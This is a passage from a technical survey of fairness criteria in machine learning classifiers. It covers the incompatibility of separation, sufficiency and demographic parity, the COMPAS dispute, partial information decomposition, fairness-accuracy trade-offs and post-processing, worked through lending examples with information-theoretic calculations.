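Sufficiency would push the bank in the opposite direction. To match group a's precision and its repayment rate among refused applicants, the bank could approve only about 37 people in group b. It would then approve 23 per cent of that group's repayers, compared with 80 per cent in group a. The decisions would contain 0.130 nats of information about group membership, the sum of the legacy term (0.046) and the CMI (0.084).

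### The incompatibility theorems

With a binary label, separation and demographic parity can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the output is independent of the label. Under separation, the approval rate in group z is

P(U=1 | z) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) p_z,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, which all groups share, and p_z is the group's base rate. The gap between two groups' approval rates is therefore TPR − FPR multiplied by the gap in base rates, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the example. It vanishes only if the base rates match or if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. The same argument works for each value of a score.

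For separation and sufficiency, we can use Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that a person in group z with output u repays are

[p_z / (1 − p_z)] × [P(u | Y=1) / P(u | Y=0)].

Under separation, the second factor is the same in every group. In the example, approval multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises them from 1.5 to 12 in group a (a precision of 0.92) and from 0.43 to 3.4 in group b (a precision of 0.77). If the base rates differ, the resulting odds can be equal across groups only when the second factor is zero or infinite, which means that the output occurs with only one of the two labels. Sufficiency requires equal odds for every output, so when base rates differ for a binary label, separation and sufficiency can both hold only if prediction is perfect.

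Chouldechova proved a version of this result for hard decisions, using the relation

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where PPV is the precision. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also share both error rates.

The proof was a response to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be classified as high-risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that precision was equal across groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. Because precision was about equal at the higher cut-offs while 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, the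 error rates had to differ.

Equal precision is a weaker condition than sufficiency, and it can hold together with equalized odds if a lender makes no false positives. Suppose the bank in the example refused every defaulter and approved 80 per cent of repayers in each group. Its precision would be 1 in both groups, but it would still violate sufficiency, because 23 per cent of refused applicants in group a would have repaid, compared with 8 per cent in group b.

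Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, obtained a conflict from a weaker requirement than separation. They require only that the average score be the same in both groups among people with Y = 1, and likewise among people with Y = 0. Call these averages s1 and s0. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p, so

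(1 − p) s0 + p s1 = p, or equivalently (1 − p) s0 = p (1 − s1).

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, s0 would have to equal both 1.5(1 − s1) and 0.43(1 − s1). The only solution is s0 = 0 and s1 = 1, which is perfect prediction. Calibration and equal averages are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

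### Where the conflicts stop

If base rates are equal, the legacy term is zero, so by the identity a predictor with zero CMI also satisfies demographic parity and sufficiency. But equal base rates do not guarantee fairness, since a bank can still treat equally creditworthy groups differently. A perfect predictor satisfies separation and sufficiency whatever the base rates, but it satisfies demographic parity only if they are equal.

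With three or more labels, separation and demographic parity can hold together even when outcomes differ between groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that this is possible under strict conditions. Suppose a bank approves 90 per cent of applicants with good credit, 50 per cent of those with middling credit and 10 per cent of those with poor credit, in every group. If the shares of good, middling and poor credit are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in group a and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in group b, the bank approves exactly half of each group. If the groups are the same size, sufficiency then fails by the full legacy term of 0.086 nats. A small change in either group's shares would usually make the approval rates unequal.

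The same conflicts affect representations. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses the earlier theorems to show that making a representation independent of Z rules out sufficiency, and that making it independent of Z given Y rules out demographic parity. The paper also extends the conflict between invariant representations and separation to problems with several labels, when the groups' label frequencies differ. This extension needs further conditions, because the bank with three credit grades is a counterexample without them.

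Separation and sufficiency can also both hold without perfect prediction. The general theorem for several labels assumes that every combination of label, group and output has positive probability, and Benger and Ligett give an example where this assumption fails. In a version of their example with three-instalment loans, each person pays each instalment independently, with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The label records which instalments a person paid, so it has eight possible values, and the predictor outputs only the number paid.

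Separation holds because the label determines the number of instalments made. Sufficiency holds because, among people who made one instalment, both groups are equally likely to have made the first, second or third. The predictor is still imperfect because it does not identify which instalment was made, but the part of the label it discards is unrelated to group membership.

The conflict remains even if small violations are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if their conditions hold approximately, either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. But a model can give up some of one criterion to better satisfy another. Benger and Ligett studied the smallest violation of sufficiency achievable at each level of CMI. If group membership doesn't help predict the label once the features are known, this minimum falls to zero as the permitted CMI rises.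 The curve of this minimum against CMI is convex, so a bank that starts from a calibrated model may be able to reduce CMI considerably by relaxing calibration a little.

If the features leave out relevant information about the group, sufficiency may be impossible. The data-processing inequality limits I(U;Z) to I(X;Z), so by the identity

I(Y;Z|U) ≥ I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y) − I(X;Z).

If the label carries more information about the group than the features do, the right-hand side is positive for every predictor. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs can cause this. Separation does not require the features to be informative about the group, since a constant prediction always satisfies it.

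### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The identity gives the totals but does not show which violations overlap. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, separate them with partial information decomposition (PID), a method for dividing what two variables jointly reveal about a third. They divide the information about Z into four nonnegative parts. One part is unique to the output and another is unique to the label. The redundant part is available from either of them, and the synergistic part appears only when we see both. The four terms of the identity are then

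I(U;Z) = unique to U + redundant

I(U;Z|Y) = unique to U + synergistic

I(Y;Z|U) = unique to Y + synergistic

I(Y;Z) = unique to Y + redundant

Hamman and Dutta illustrate each part with an employer choosing between applicants from two equally large groups. Here are their cases in nats:

| Employer's decisions | Part | Demographic parity violation | CMI | Sufficiency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
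| Hires only one group, though both are equally qualified | Unique to U | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Hires exactly the qualified people, and qualification matches group for 90% | Redundant | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Hires the qualified half of one group and the unqualified half of the other | Synergistic | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Tosses a coin, and qualification matches group for 90% | Unique to Y | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |

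The third employer hires half of each group, so an auditor who checked only hiring rates would find nothing wrong. The disparity appears only when the auditor looks at decisions and qualifications together.

PID also helps explain why reducing one violation sometimes reduces another. Demographic parity and separation share the part that is unique to the output, so removing it improves both. In Hertweck and Räz's experiments with logistic regression on three data sets, penalising either I(U;Z) or CMI also lowered the other. Separation and sufficiency share only the synergistic part, and penalising one did not reliably improve the other. The one favourable result was on German credit data, where a sufficiency penalty seemed to improve separation.

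Hamman and Dutta trained neural networks on the Adult income data with various fairness penalties and measured the four parts. The legacy term for gender was 0.026 nats throughout. With an equalized-odds penalty, CMI fell to about 0.001 nats, leaving 0.008 redundant and 0.018 unique to the label. With penalties for violating all three criteria, every part fell to zero except the one unique to the label, which equalled the full 0.026 nats. This is not a good compromise, because for a binary label with unequal base rates, only predictions that are independent of the label can satisfy both demographic parity and separation exactly. A model that predicts the same income for everyone would give the same figures.

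The main weakness of PID is that ordinary mutual information does not determine the parts. There are four unknowns but only three independent equations, so one part needs its own definition. Hamman and Dutta define the information unique to the output as the smallest CMI among all joint distributions that keep the observed relations between output and group and between label and group. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews many competing measures, which can divide the same data differently. The choice of measure does not matter when CMI is exactly zero, because the synergistic part and the part unique to the output are then both zero. In the lending example, the redundant part is 0.0229 nats and the part unique to the label is 0.0233 nats.

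Hamman and Dutta's results for the case where one criterion holds also follow directly from the identity, since its terms are nonnegative. PID adds the most when all three criteria fail, because it can then distinguish a disparity also present in the labels from one the model introduced.

### Why condition on the label

The main argument for separation over demographic parity is still the one Hardt and colleagues made in 2016, that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, but separation does not. Xu gives the same reason for using separation in such cases. This argument does not address how much accuracy an imperfect model loses under separation.

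Demographic parity also permits careless decisions. An employer could select carefully from one group and at random from another, and still hire the same share of each. Separation forbids this because qualified people in the second group would be less likely to be hired. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that equal average scores are often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, although the law requires demographic parity in some settings.

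The perfect predictor satisfies both separation and sufficiency, so it gives no reason to prefer separation. The argument for preferring it is about whom mistakes harm. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer term. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the extra term multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a high-risk classification adds two years and the rates are 0.4 and 0.2, non-reoffenders in the first group serve 0.4 years more on average than those in the second, even if precision is equal across the groups.

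Supporters of sufficiency reply that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If it does not, a judge who sees two defendants with the same score has a reason to treat them differently based on race. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* gives another argument, which applies to systems that can decline to decide when their confidence is low. Raising the confidence threshold increases precision in every group if the score is calibrated within groups, but can make one group's results worse if it is not.

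Ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency without any penalty, and Hertweck and Räz found that adding one improved it only slightly. Separation usually requires a deliberate intervention, but its penalty is easier to compute when the label has only a few values, because conditioning on Y divides the data into classes. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* penalises violations of sufficiency in a representation, which requires conditioning on continuous learned features, and it trains a separate model for each group to approximate an upper bound on I(Y;Z|U). The case for conditioning on Y still depends on whether the recorded label is a fair account of what people did.

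## How much predictive accuracy the constraint costs

Group membership often helps to predict the label, so a bank that makes its predictions independent of the group given the label usually loses some accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data. To study this loss, Xu plots each possible predictor as a point, with its violation, I(U;Z|Y), on the horizontal axis and its utility, I(U;Y), on the vertical axis. The separation-utility frontier is the curve of the highest utility achievable at each level of violation. Utility here reflects log-loss rather than the share of correct decisions. The lowest log-loss achievable when predicting Y from U is H(Y) − I(U;Y), so each nat of utility lost raises this minimum by a nat.

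A lending example illustrates the theorems, using a distribution from *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). Half of all applicants repay. Group a contains 90 per cent of the repayers and 10 per cent of the defaulters. The only feature, X, is whether an applicant has a clean payment record. In both groups, 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters have one.

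| The bank approves | Utility (nats) | CMI (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group a | 0.368 | 0.325 | 90% |
| People in group a with a clean record | 0.313 | 0.095 | 85% |
| Everyone with a clean record | 0.193 | 0 | 80% |

Of the 16 yes-or-no rules that use only the record and the group, none has more utility than any of these three without also having a higher CMI.

### Why the information budget does not prove a trade-off

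By the chain rule, utility and violation add up to I(U;(Y,Z)), and this total varies between predictors. It is 0.693 nats for the first rule in the table, 0.409 for the second and 0.193 for the third, and utility and violation fall together across the three. If the total were fixed, removing a nat of violation would add a nat of utility.

Xu also shows that the total of utility and violation cannot exceed I((X,Z);Y) + H(Z|Y), which is 0.441 + 0.325 = 0.766 nats in the example. The first term is the limit on utility alone and the second is the limit on violation alone, so adding them gives no new restriction. The bound allows a predictor to have the highest possible utility and a CMI of zero, as a perfect predictor does when the features determine the label. Any proof that the fairness constraint reduces utility therefore needs assumptions about the data.

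### Choosing between rules with a public coin toss

With deterministic rules, the frontier in the example is a step function. If a bank allows a CMI of at most 0.05 nats, the best it can use is the clean-record rule, which has a utility of 0.193, because the next rule on the frontier has a CMI of 0.095.

The bank can do better by tossing a coin to choose between rules and publishing the result, which Xu calls revealed randomisation. The result N is independent of X, Y and Z and counts as part of the output, so U is the pair (N, U_N), where U_n is the decision under rule n. The main theorem is that the best frontier achievable this way is the concave closure of the deterministic frontier, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it, like a string stretched over the staircase.

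The proof uses the chain rule again. Because the coin reveals nothing about the label,

I((N,U_N);Y) = I(N;Y) + I(U_N;Y|N) = 0 + Σ_n P(n) I(U_n;Y).

The same steps give I((N,U_N);Z|Y) = Σ_n P(n) I(U_n;Z|Y). The randomised predictor's point on the plot is therefore the weighted average of the points of the rules it chooses between. The bank can achieve any weighted average by choosing each rule with probability equal to its weight. Every weighted average lies in the smallest closed convex region that contains all the deterministic points, because a straight line would separate any point outside that region from all of them, and no line can separate points from their average.

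Two rules are enough because the plot has only two dimensions. Each point on the upper edge of this convex region either is one of the original points or lies on a segment between two of them. With infinitely many rules, mixtures of two may not reach the edge exactly, but they can come as close to it as we like.

In the example, a bank with a tolerance of 0.05 nats would use the second rule with probability 0.52 and the clean-record rule otherwise. This gives a CMI of 0.52 × 0.095 + 0.48 × 0 ≈ 0.05 nats and a utility of 0.52 × 0.313 + 0.48 × 0.193 ≈ 0.256 nats, compared with 0.193 nats without randomizing.

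### The price of the last reductions

Because the curve is concave, each further reduction in CMI of the same size lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Moving from the first rule to the second lowers utility by 0.055 nats and CMI by 0.230 nats, a loss of 0.24 nats of utility per nat of CMI removed. Moving from the second to the third lowers utility by 0.121 nats and CMI by only 0.095 nats, a loss of 1.27 per nat. Accuracy falls by five percentage points in each move, even though the second removes less than half as much CMI.

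These trade-offs also determine which rule a penalty selects. A bank that maximises I(U;Y) − λ I(U;Z|Y) over deterministic rules will choose the first rule if λ is below 0.24, the second if it is between 0.24 and 1.27, and the third above that. As λ rises gradually, the bank's choice therefore changes abruptly at two points. To reach a CMI between those of two rules, the bank has to randomise between them.

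Concavity does not imply that the last reductions in CMI greatly reduce utility, since a straight line is also concave. In Xu's experiments, the loss of utility rose steeply near zero CMI on bank-marketing data but stayed small on the Adult income data. Xu suggests a quick way to estimate utility at zero CMI on a new data set, which is to measure utility and CMI for a model trained without Z and for one trained with it, then extend the line through the two points to zero CMI. If both points are on the frontier, the line is an upper limit on the frontier to their left, but the estimate can still be far too high. A line through the first two rules in the table gives a utility of 0.291 at zero CMI, when the true value is 0.193. If the trained models fall short of the frontier, as real models generally do, the line may not be an upper limit.

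### When more utility requires a violation

Xu's necessity theorem identifies a setting in which exact separation has an unavoidable cost. It makes two assumptions:

- X is independent of Z given Y, so that the features have the same distribution in every group among people with the same label.
- Labels and groups overlap. For discrete variables this means that every label occurs in every group. In general, any set of label-group pairs that would have positive probability if Y and Z were independent must also have positive probability in the actual data.

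Under these assumptions, the highest utility a predictor can have with I(U;Z|Y) = 0 is that of the best predictor that ignores Z.

Any predictor f(X,Z) with zero CMI can be replaced by one that ignores Z and has the same utility. The replacement is f(X,z0) for one fixed group z0, which treats everyone as a member of that group. By the first assumption, people with label y have the same feature distribution overall as in group z0, so the new predictor's outputs for them are distributed as the old one's were in group z0. Because the old predictor had zero CMI, its outputs had that same distribution among everyone with label y. Both predictors' outputs therefore have the same joint distribution with the label, which gives them the same utility.

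In the lending example, both assumptions hold. The clean-record rule is the best fair rule, and the other two gain their extra utility entirely from using the group. The fair rule loses much utility because the repayment rates are so different, at 90 per cent in group a and 10 per cent in group b. If the rates were equal, the first assumption would make Z independent of the features and label together, and a bank would lose nothing by ignoring Z.

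The overlap assumption excludes cases like Y = Z, where everyone in one group repays and everyone in the other defaults. Suppose the groups are the same size and X is pure noise. Z does not vary among people with the same label, so the first assumption holds and the predictor U = Z has zero CMI. U = Z also predicts repayment perfectly, with a utility of 0.693 nats, while a predictor that ignores Z has zero utility.

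The theorem still applies when its assumption is only narrowly satisfied. If 1 per cent of each label class belongs to the "wrong" group, for example, exact separation reduces utility to zero. Approving one whole group and refusing the other has a utility of 0.637 nats and a CMI of only 0.056 nats, although the bank would be refusing every creditworthy member of the second group. This rule looks like a good trade-off on the plot because CMI gives little weight to a group that is rare within a label.

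### How plausible is the first assumption?

If the features X are independent of the protected attribute Z given the label Y, every model that uses only X satisfies equalized odds, whatever its form or cut-off. This independence is unlikely in rich data, where redundant encodings of Z usually help predict a person's group even among people who all repaid their loans.

Measurements on standard data sets mostly suggest that the first assumption does not hold. If it did, the total variation distance between the features of people with Y = 1 and those with Y = 0 would be the same overall and within each group. *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) estimated these distances for two groups using neural networks. On the COMPAS data they were 0.55 overall but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the groups, and on law-school data they were 0.61, 0.44 and 0.42.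 Adult came closer to equality, with 0.65, 0.55 and 0.60. The estimates are rough, but the differences on COMPAS are large. Xu later found that a model trained on Adult without gender had a CMI near zero. This is consistent with the assumption but only weak evidence for it, because the assumption concerns every possible function of the features and the result concerns a single model.

Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios in which the assumption fails. In the first, an insurer knows an applicant's driving record, which is related to the group only through the outcome, and the languages spoken at home, which are a proxy for the group. Dropping the proxy restores the assumption. In the second, wealth differs between groups and directly affects whether people repay. Using wealth alone violates equalized odds, and the best fair score subtracts a group-specific amount from it. They construct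 versions of the two scenarios in which the label, the group, the most accurate score and the best fair score have the same joint distribution. An auditor with only these four variables could not tell whether the most accurate score relies on a proxy for the group or on wealth.

When the first assumption fails, the best predictor that ignores Z is no longer a reliable benchmark. The best fair predictor can have less utility, as in the wealth scenario, or more. For example, suppose two equally large groups each repay at a rate of one half, and a feature equals 1 for repayers in group a and defaulters in group b, and 0 for everyone else. The feature alone doesn't help predict repayment, but combined with the group it identifies every repayer, so a bank that uses Z can be perfectly accurate and perfectly fair.

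Xu notes that under suitable conditions one can transform the features so that they are independent of Z given Y but still predict the label. The theorem then applies to the transformed features, but it does not cover the additional loss of accuracy from information discarded in the transformation.

### What is known without these assumptions

Xu acknowledges that it is still an open question when a strict trade-off is unavoidable for arbitrary distributions. For yes-or-no labels and decisions, other results set limits on accuracy without assumptions about how X and Z are related.

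Let p be P(Y=1) and let T_z be the total variation distance between the features of repayers and defaulters in group z. No decision rule can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than T_z in that group. Under equalized odds all groups share both rates, so the group with the smallest distance limits everyone. Zhong and Tandon derive from this that

accuracy ≤ max(p, 1−p) + min(p, 1−p) × min_z T_z.

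In the lending example, T_z is 0.6 in both groups and the accuracy limit is 0.8, which the clean-record rule attains. On real data, Zhong and Tandon estimated that exact equalized odds lowers the limit from 0.801 to 0.695 for COMPAS, from 0.814 to 0.724 for the law-school data and from 0.914 to 0.890 for Adult. Allowing each of the two error-rate gaps to reach 0.05 raises the constrained COMPAS limit to 0.723. Real classifiers may reach neither limit, so the differences between the limits don't measure how much accuracy a real classifier loses to the constraint. The estimation method also tends to understate the distances, which would make the estimated limits too low.

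*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) links the error of a fair decision rule to the difference in approval rates. If two groups have different base rates and a decision satisfies separation, its error rate is at least

min(p, 1−p) × (1 − gap in approval rates / gap in base rates).

If two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a bank that satisfies separation and keeps their approval rates within 0.10 of each other must get at least 30 per cent of its decisions wrong. If it allows a gap of 0.21, the minimum falls to 13.5 per cent.

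Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best achievable tradeoff between fairness and accuracy for equal opportunity and demographic parity. They need only each person's group and probability of having Y = 1. They can estimate the cut-offs, error and disparity without training a fair model, because the optimal rule under either criterion approves people whose probability exceeds a group-specific cut-off. Their method does not cover equalized odds, but every predictor that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the lowest error under equal opportunity is a lower bound on the error under equalized odds.

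These limits all assume a fixed set of features, and the theoretical ones describe the best possible predictor, which a model in use rarely matches. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) points out that a trade-off is inevitable if the most accurate model has unequal errors and cannot be improved for the worst-off group. In practice, researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had. Better features move the frontier between accuracy and fairness, and a poorly trained model can improve on both before it reaches that frontier.

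### Group-specific thresholds after training

The classical way to reach exact equalized odds is to adjust the trained model's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues do. The bank in the first numerical example of 1,000 applicants had a false positive rate of 0.30 and a true positive rate of 0.90 in group a, and 0.20 and 0.70 in group b. Plot each group as a point with these coordinates. By randomly refusing some of the people whom the model approves, the bank can move a group's point in a straight line towards (0, 0), where it approves nobody. By randomly approving some of those whom the model refuses, it can move the point towards (1, 1), where it approves everyone. With combinations of the two it can reach any point in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), the group's original point and (1, 1). (It can also reach points below the diagonal, but those are worse than guessing.)

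Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the bank must choose from the area where the two triangles overlap. The most accurate choice is the corner where their upper edges cross, at a false positive rate of 0.238 and a true positive rate of 0.714. To get there, the bank refuses a random 21 per cent of the people in group a that the model approved, and approves a random 5 per cent of the people in group b that the model refused.

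The constraint severely reduces accuracy, from 81.2 to 72.8 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for approving everyone. Removing 0.024 nats of CMI lowers utility from 0.156 to 0.096 nats. About 89 creditworthy people in group a lose their loans, while only about three in group b gain one.

A score gives the bank more options than a hard decision. Each cut-off yields a point on the group's ROC curve, and the bank can reach any point on the line between two of these by randomising between their cut-offs. It approves everyone above both cut-offs, refuses everyone below both, and decides at random for those in between. The achievable region for each group is the area between the diagonal and its ROC curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by straight lines. Equalized odds again confines the bank to the area that all groups share, whose upper edge is the lowest of the groups' curves at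 each false positive rate. In effect, the bank must classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts worst. Equal opportunity requires no randomising if the curves are continuous, because the bank only has to match true positive rates across groups.

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They considered a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalized odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it stopped the lender from taking advantage of the scores' greater accuracy for white applicants.

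### What the coin toss does

Exact equalized odds often requires randomised predictions. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) shows that a deterministic predictor can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, such as independence of X and Z given Y, whereas a randomised one can generally satisfy it and still be useful. Randomisation can also help with other criteria, such as demographic parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which every fair deterministic classifier is wrong half the time, while a fair randomised one is wrong three eighths of the time.

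The coin in this method must stay hidden, unlike the one in Xu's theorem. With a public coin, the CMI of a mixture is an average of the CMIs of its rules. Since these are nonnegative, the average is zero only if every rule used with positive probability has zero CMI. If the first bank's original decision is the only feature available, the only fair deterministic rules are to approve everyone or refuse everyone, so the utility at zero CMI is zero with a public coin. With a hidden coin, it is 0.096 nats. Hardt and colleagues' method can therefore exceed Xu's frontier. The difference disappears if the features include enough irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of an account number, for a deterministic rule to use in place of the coin.

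Applicants have reason to object to either kind of randomisation. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that everyone between the two cut-offs has the same chance of approval whatever their score, while two people with almost identical scores on either side of a cut-off have different chances. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that randomising decisions for the better-predicted group makes that group worse off without helping the other. This nearly happens at the first bank, where 89 good payers lose loans and three gain them. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender also bears the cost, and so has an incentive to collect features that better predict repayment in the group where its predictions are currently worst.

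### When adjusting afterwards is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that the best predictor satisfying equalized odds can be derived from the group and the true probability of repayment given X and Z. A bank that starts from this probability can therefore match that predictor by adjusting the score afterwards. If the bank starts from an estimate instead, the result may be slightly worse. When the share of people above any cut-off, within each group and label, differs by at most 0.01 between the estimated and true probabilities, the extra loss is at most 2√2 × 0.01, or about 0.03 for a loss between 0 and 1.

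Starting from the best hard decision gives no such guarantee. In the lending example with payment records, the most accurate rule approves everyone in group a and no one in group b. Its decisions don't depend on the payment record, so no later adjustment can recover that information. As Woodworth and colleagues point out, the only fair rules the bank can derive from it ignore the applicant altogether and are right half the time, while the clean-record rule is fair and right 80 per cent of the time. The underlying probabilities are 0.97 with a clean record and 0.69 without one in group a, and 0.31 and 0.03 in group b. If the bank had started from these, cut-offs of 0.8 for group a and 0.1 for group b would have reproduced the clean-record rule exactly.

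A model that is too simple may also fail to produce a good score. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model restricted to few features can fail in the same way even when it predicts probabilities, because it uses its limited capacity on Z and leaves out X. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) does not require each applicant's group to be known when the decision is made. Instead, it trains a second model to predict the group from the features, or the group and label jointly for equalized odds.

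Tang and Zhang prove that the best predictor trained with the constraint, using all the features, performs at least as well as the best one adjusted after training, and often better. But finding the best predictor during training is harder, and Woodworth and colleagues prove that learning a fair binary classifier is computationally intractable in general. For finite samples, they recommend imposing an approximate constraint during training, then using fresh data to correct the remaining disparity.

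## Learning a compressed representation that satisfies the constraint

A bank that corrects its decisions after training can use only the information that the trained model keeps about each applicant. It can avoid this limit by applying the constraint earlier, to a representation U computed from the features, and then training an ordinary classifier on U. The CMI of any decision based only on U is no higher than that of U itself. Ghassami and colleagues used this approach in 2018, adapting the information bottleneck, a technique for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen variable.

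### A bottleneck with two limits

They look for a random rule, P(u|x), that turns features into a representation and solves

maximise I(U;Y) subject to I(Z;U|Y) ≤ C and I(X;U) ≤ D.

I(U;Y) is the representation's utility, and C is the tolerance for unfairness. D limits how much U reveals about the features as a whole. This limit is meant to prevent overfitting, because a representation that keeps every detail of an applicant's file also keeps the coincidences of the training sample. With D = ln 2, for example, U can record without error which of two equally common classes an applicant belongs to, but nothing more. The bank then predicts whichever label has the lower expected loss given U.

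Ghassami and colleagues assume that the protected attribute does not help predict the label once the features are known. They argue that otherwise the attribute would be a direct cause of the label, and using it would not be discriminatory. Many people would dispute that argument, but the method barely depends on the assumption, because replacing P(z|x) with P(z|x,y) in the algorithm below removes the need for it.

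Because U depends only on X, the chain rule splits the total information in U into three nonnegative parts:

I(X;U) = I(U;Y) + I(U;Z|Y) + I(X;U|Y,Z).

D consists of the useful part, the unfair part (the CMI) and leftover detail about the features, so the CMI can never exceed D. But compression alone does not determine which part is removed first. In the earlier lending example, the group predicts repayment better than the payment record does. Suppose the bank sees the record and an address that reveals the group.

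| What U records | I(X;U) | I(U;Y) | CMI | Leftover detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Payment record | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.500 |

The two representations are equally compressed, so an information bottleneck without the fairness constraint would always select the one that encodes the group over the one that encodes the record. Only a separate limit or penalty on CMI can make it select the record instead.

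### Three alternating updates

To solve the problem, Ghassami and colleagues replace the limits with weights and minimise

L = α I(X;U) + β I(Z;U|Y) − I(U;Y).

In the table, the payment record has the lower L whenever β is above 0.54, whatever the value of α.

The algorithm treats U as a set of codes and works with three distributions: the encoder Q(u|x), the overall share R(u) of each code, and the label frequencies S(y|u) among people with that code. From a starting guess, it repeats three steps:

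1. Q(u|x) ← R(u) exp(f(x,u)) / N(x), where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to one
2. R(u) ← Σ_x P(x) Q(u|x)
3. S(y|u) ← Σ_x P(x,y) Q(u|x) / R(u)

The function f, which decides who receives which code, is

f(x,u) = (β/α) Σ_y P(y|x) D(P(Z|x) ‖ P(Z|u,y)) − (1/α) D(P(Y|x) ‖ S(Y|u)).

The first term steers applicants towards codes in which people with the same label mostly come from other groups, which mixes the groups. The second steers them towards codes whose members repay at a similar rate to their own.

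Ghassami and colleagues prove that L converges to a stationary point when β is small enough. For fixed R and S, the objective without the fairness term is convex in Q, and they argue that adding a small enough multiple of any other function keeps it convex. Each step then lowers L, which cannot fall below −I(X;Y). They do not say how small β has to be. They also do not guarantee the lowest possible L, so they recommend trying several starting points. They mention experiments in which the algorithm almost always reached a local minimum, but they give no details and leave tests on real data to future work.

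### Does failure to converge reveal a limit on fairness?

Ghassami and colleagues infer from the restriction on β that some levels of fairness may be unachievable at a given accuracy, and that this may imply an inherent bound on the fairness of any algorithm. This does not follow. A representation that is the same for everyone has zero CMI on any data set, so any upper limit on CMI can be met. Requiring a certain accuracy can limit fairness, but the point at which one algorithm breaks down does not show where that limit is.

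A small example shows the algorithm breaking down where there is no limit at all. Suppose the only feature is membership of one of two equal groups, and the label is a coin toss unrelated to it. The best representation reveals nothing, which gives L = 0, the minimum. Let the encoder assign code 1 to people in group a with probability q and to people in group b with probability 1 − q. One round of updates gives

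q_new / (1 − q_new) = [(1 − q) / q]^(β/α).

If β is less than α, q converges to 0.5, the correct value. If β is twice α, starting from q = 0.6 gives 0.31, then 0.84, then 0.04. With each update, the codes swap between the groups and reveal group membership more clearly, even though perfect fairness would require no tradeoff.

The problem arises in the first step, where the algorithm computes P(Z|u,y) from the previous round's encoder. P(Z|u,y) depends on the current encoder, so a large β makes the step overshoot. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that several information terms of this kind are convex in the encoder, and their argument also applies to I(Z;U|Y) if we swap the label and the protected attribute. The first step is therefore a convex problem for every positive β. A bank that solved it exactly in each round would never raise L, however large β was, but it could still end up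 in a poor local minimum because −I(U;Y) is concave.

Establishing a real limit requires finding the minimum over all methods of a given kind. The same three researchers, Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, did this in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021). They acknowledge that the 2018 problem is not convex and replace it with one that is. They keep an existing classifier fixed and randomly alter its inputs, choosing the alteration that minimises the divergence between two groups' predictions given the label, subject to a cap on expected error. Standard solvers find the global minimum, so the result is a lower bound on discrimination for that classifier at that error level. If the alteration may depend on Z, the bound falls to zero once the cap is high enough. The result therefore supports a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but does not show that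 any level of fairness is unattainable.

Khodadadian and colleagues also replaced CMI, which is weak when one group is very small, with total variation distance. This makes the problem a linear program. For yes-or-no labels, they show that altering inputs can reproduce any adjustment of the classifier's decisions if the classifier always approves some set of features and always refuses another. The bank can then force either decision by replacing the applicant's features with the set that produces it.

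### From tables to neural networks

The 2018 algorithm needs a table of probabilities for every combination of features, which is impossible for photographs or long credit files. Neural versions use an encoder that computes a mean and a variance from X and draws U from the corresponding normal distribution. Since the exact information terms are then intractable, training uses bounds:

I(X;U) ≤ average of D(P(U|x) ‖ Q(U))

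I(U;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of ln Q(Y|U)

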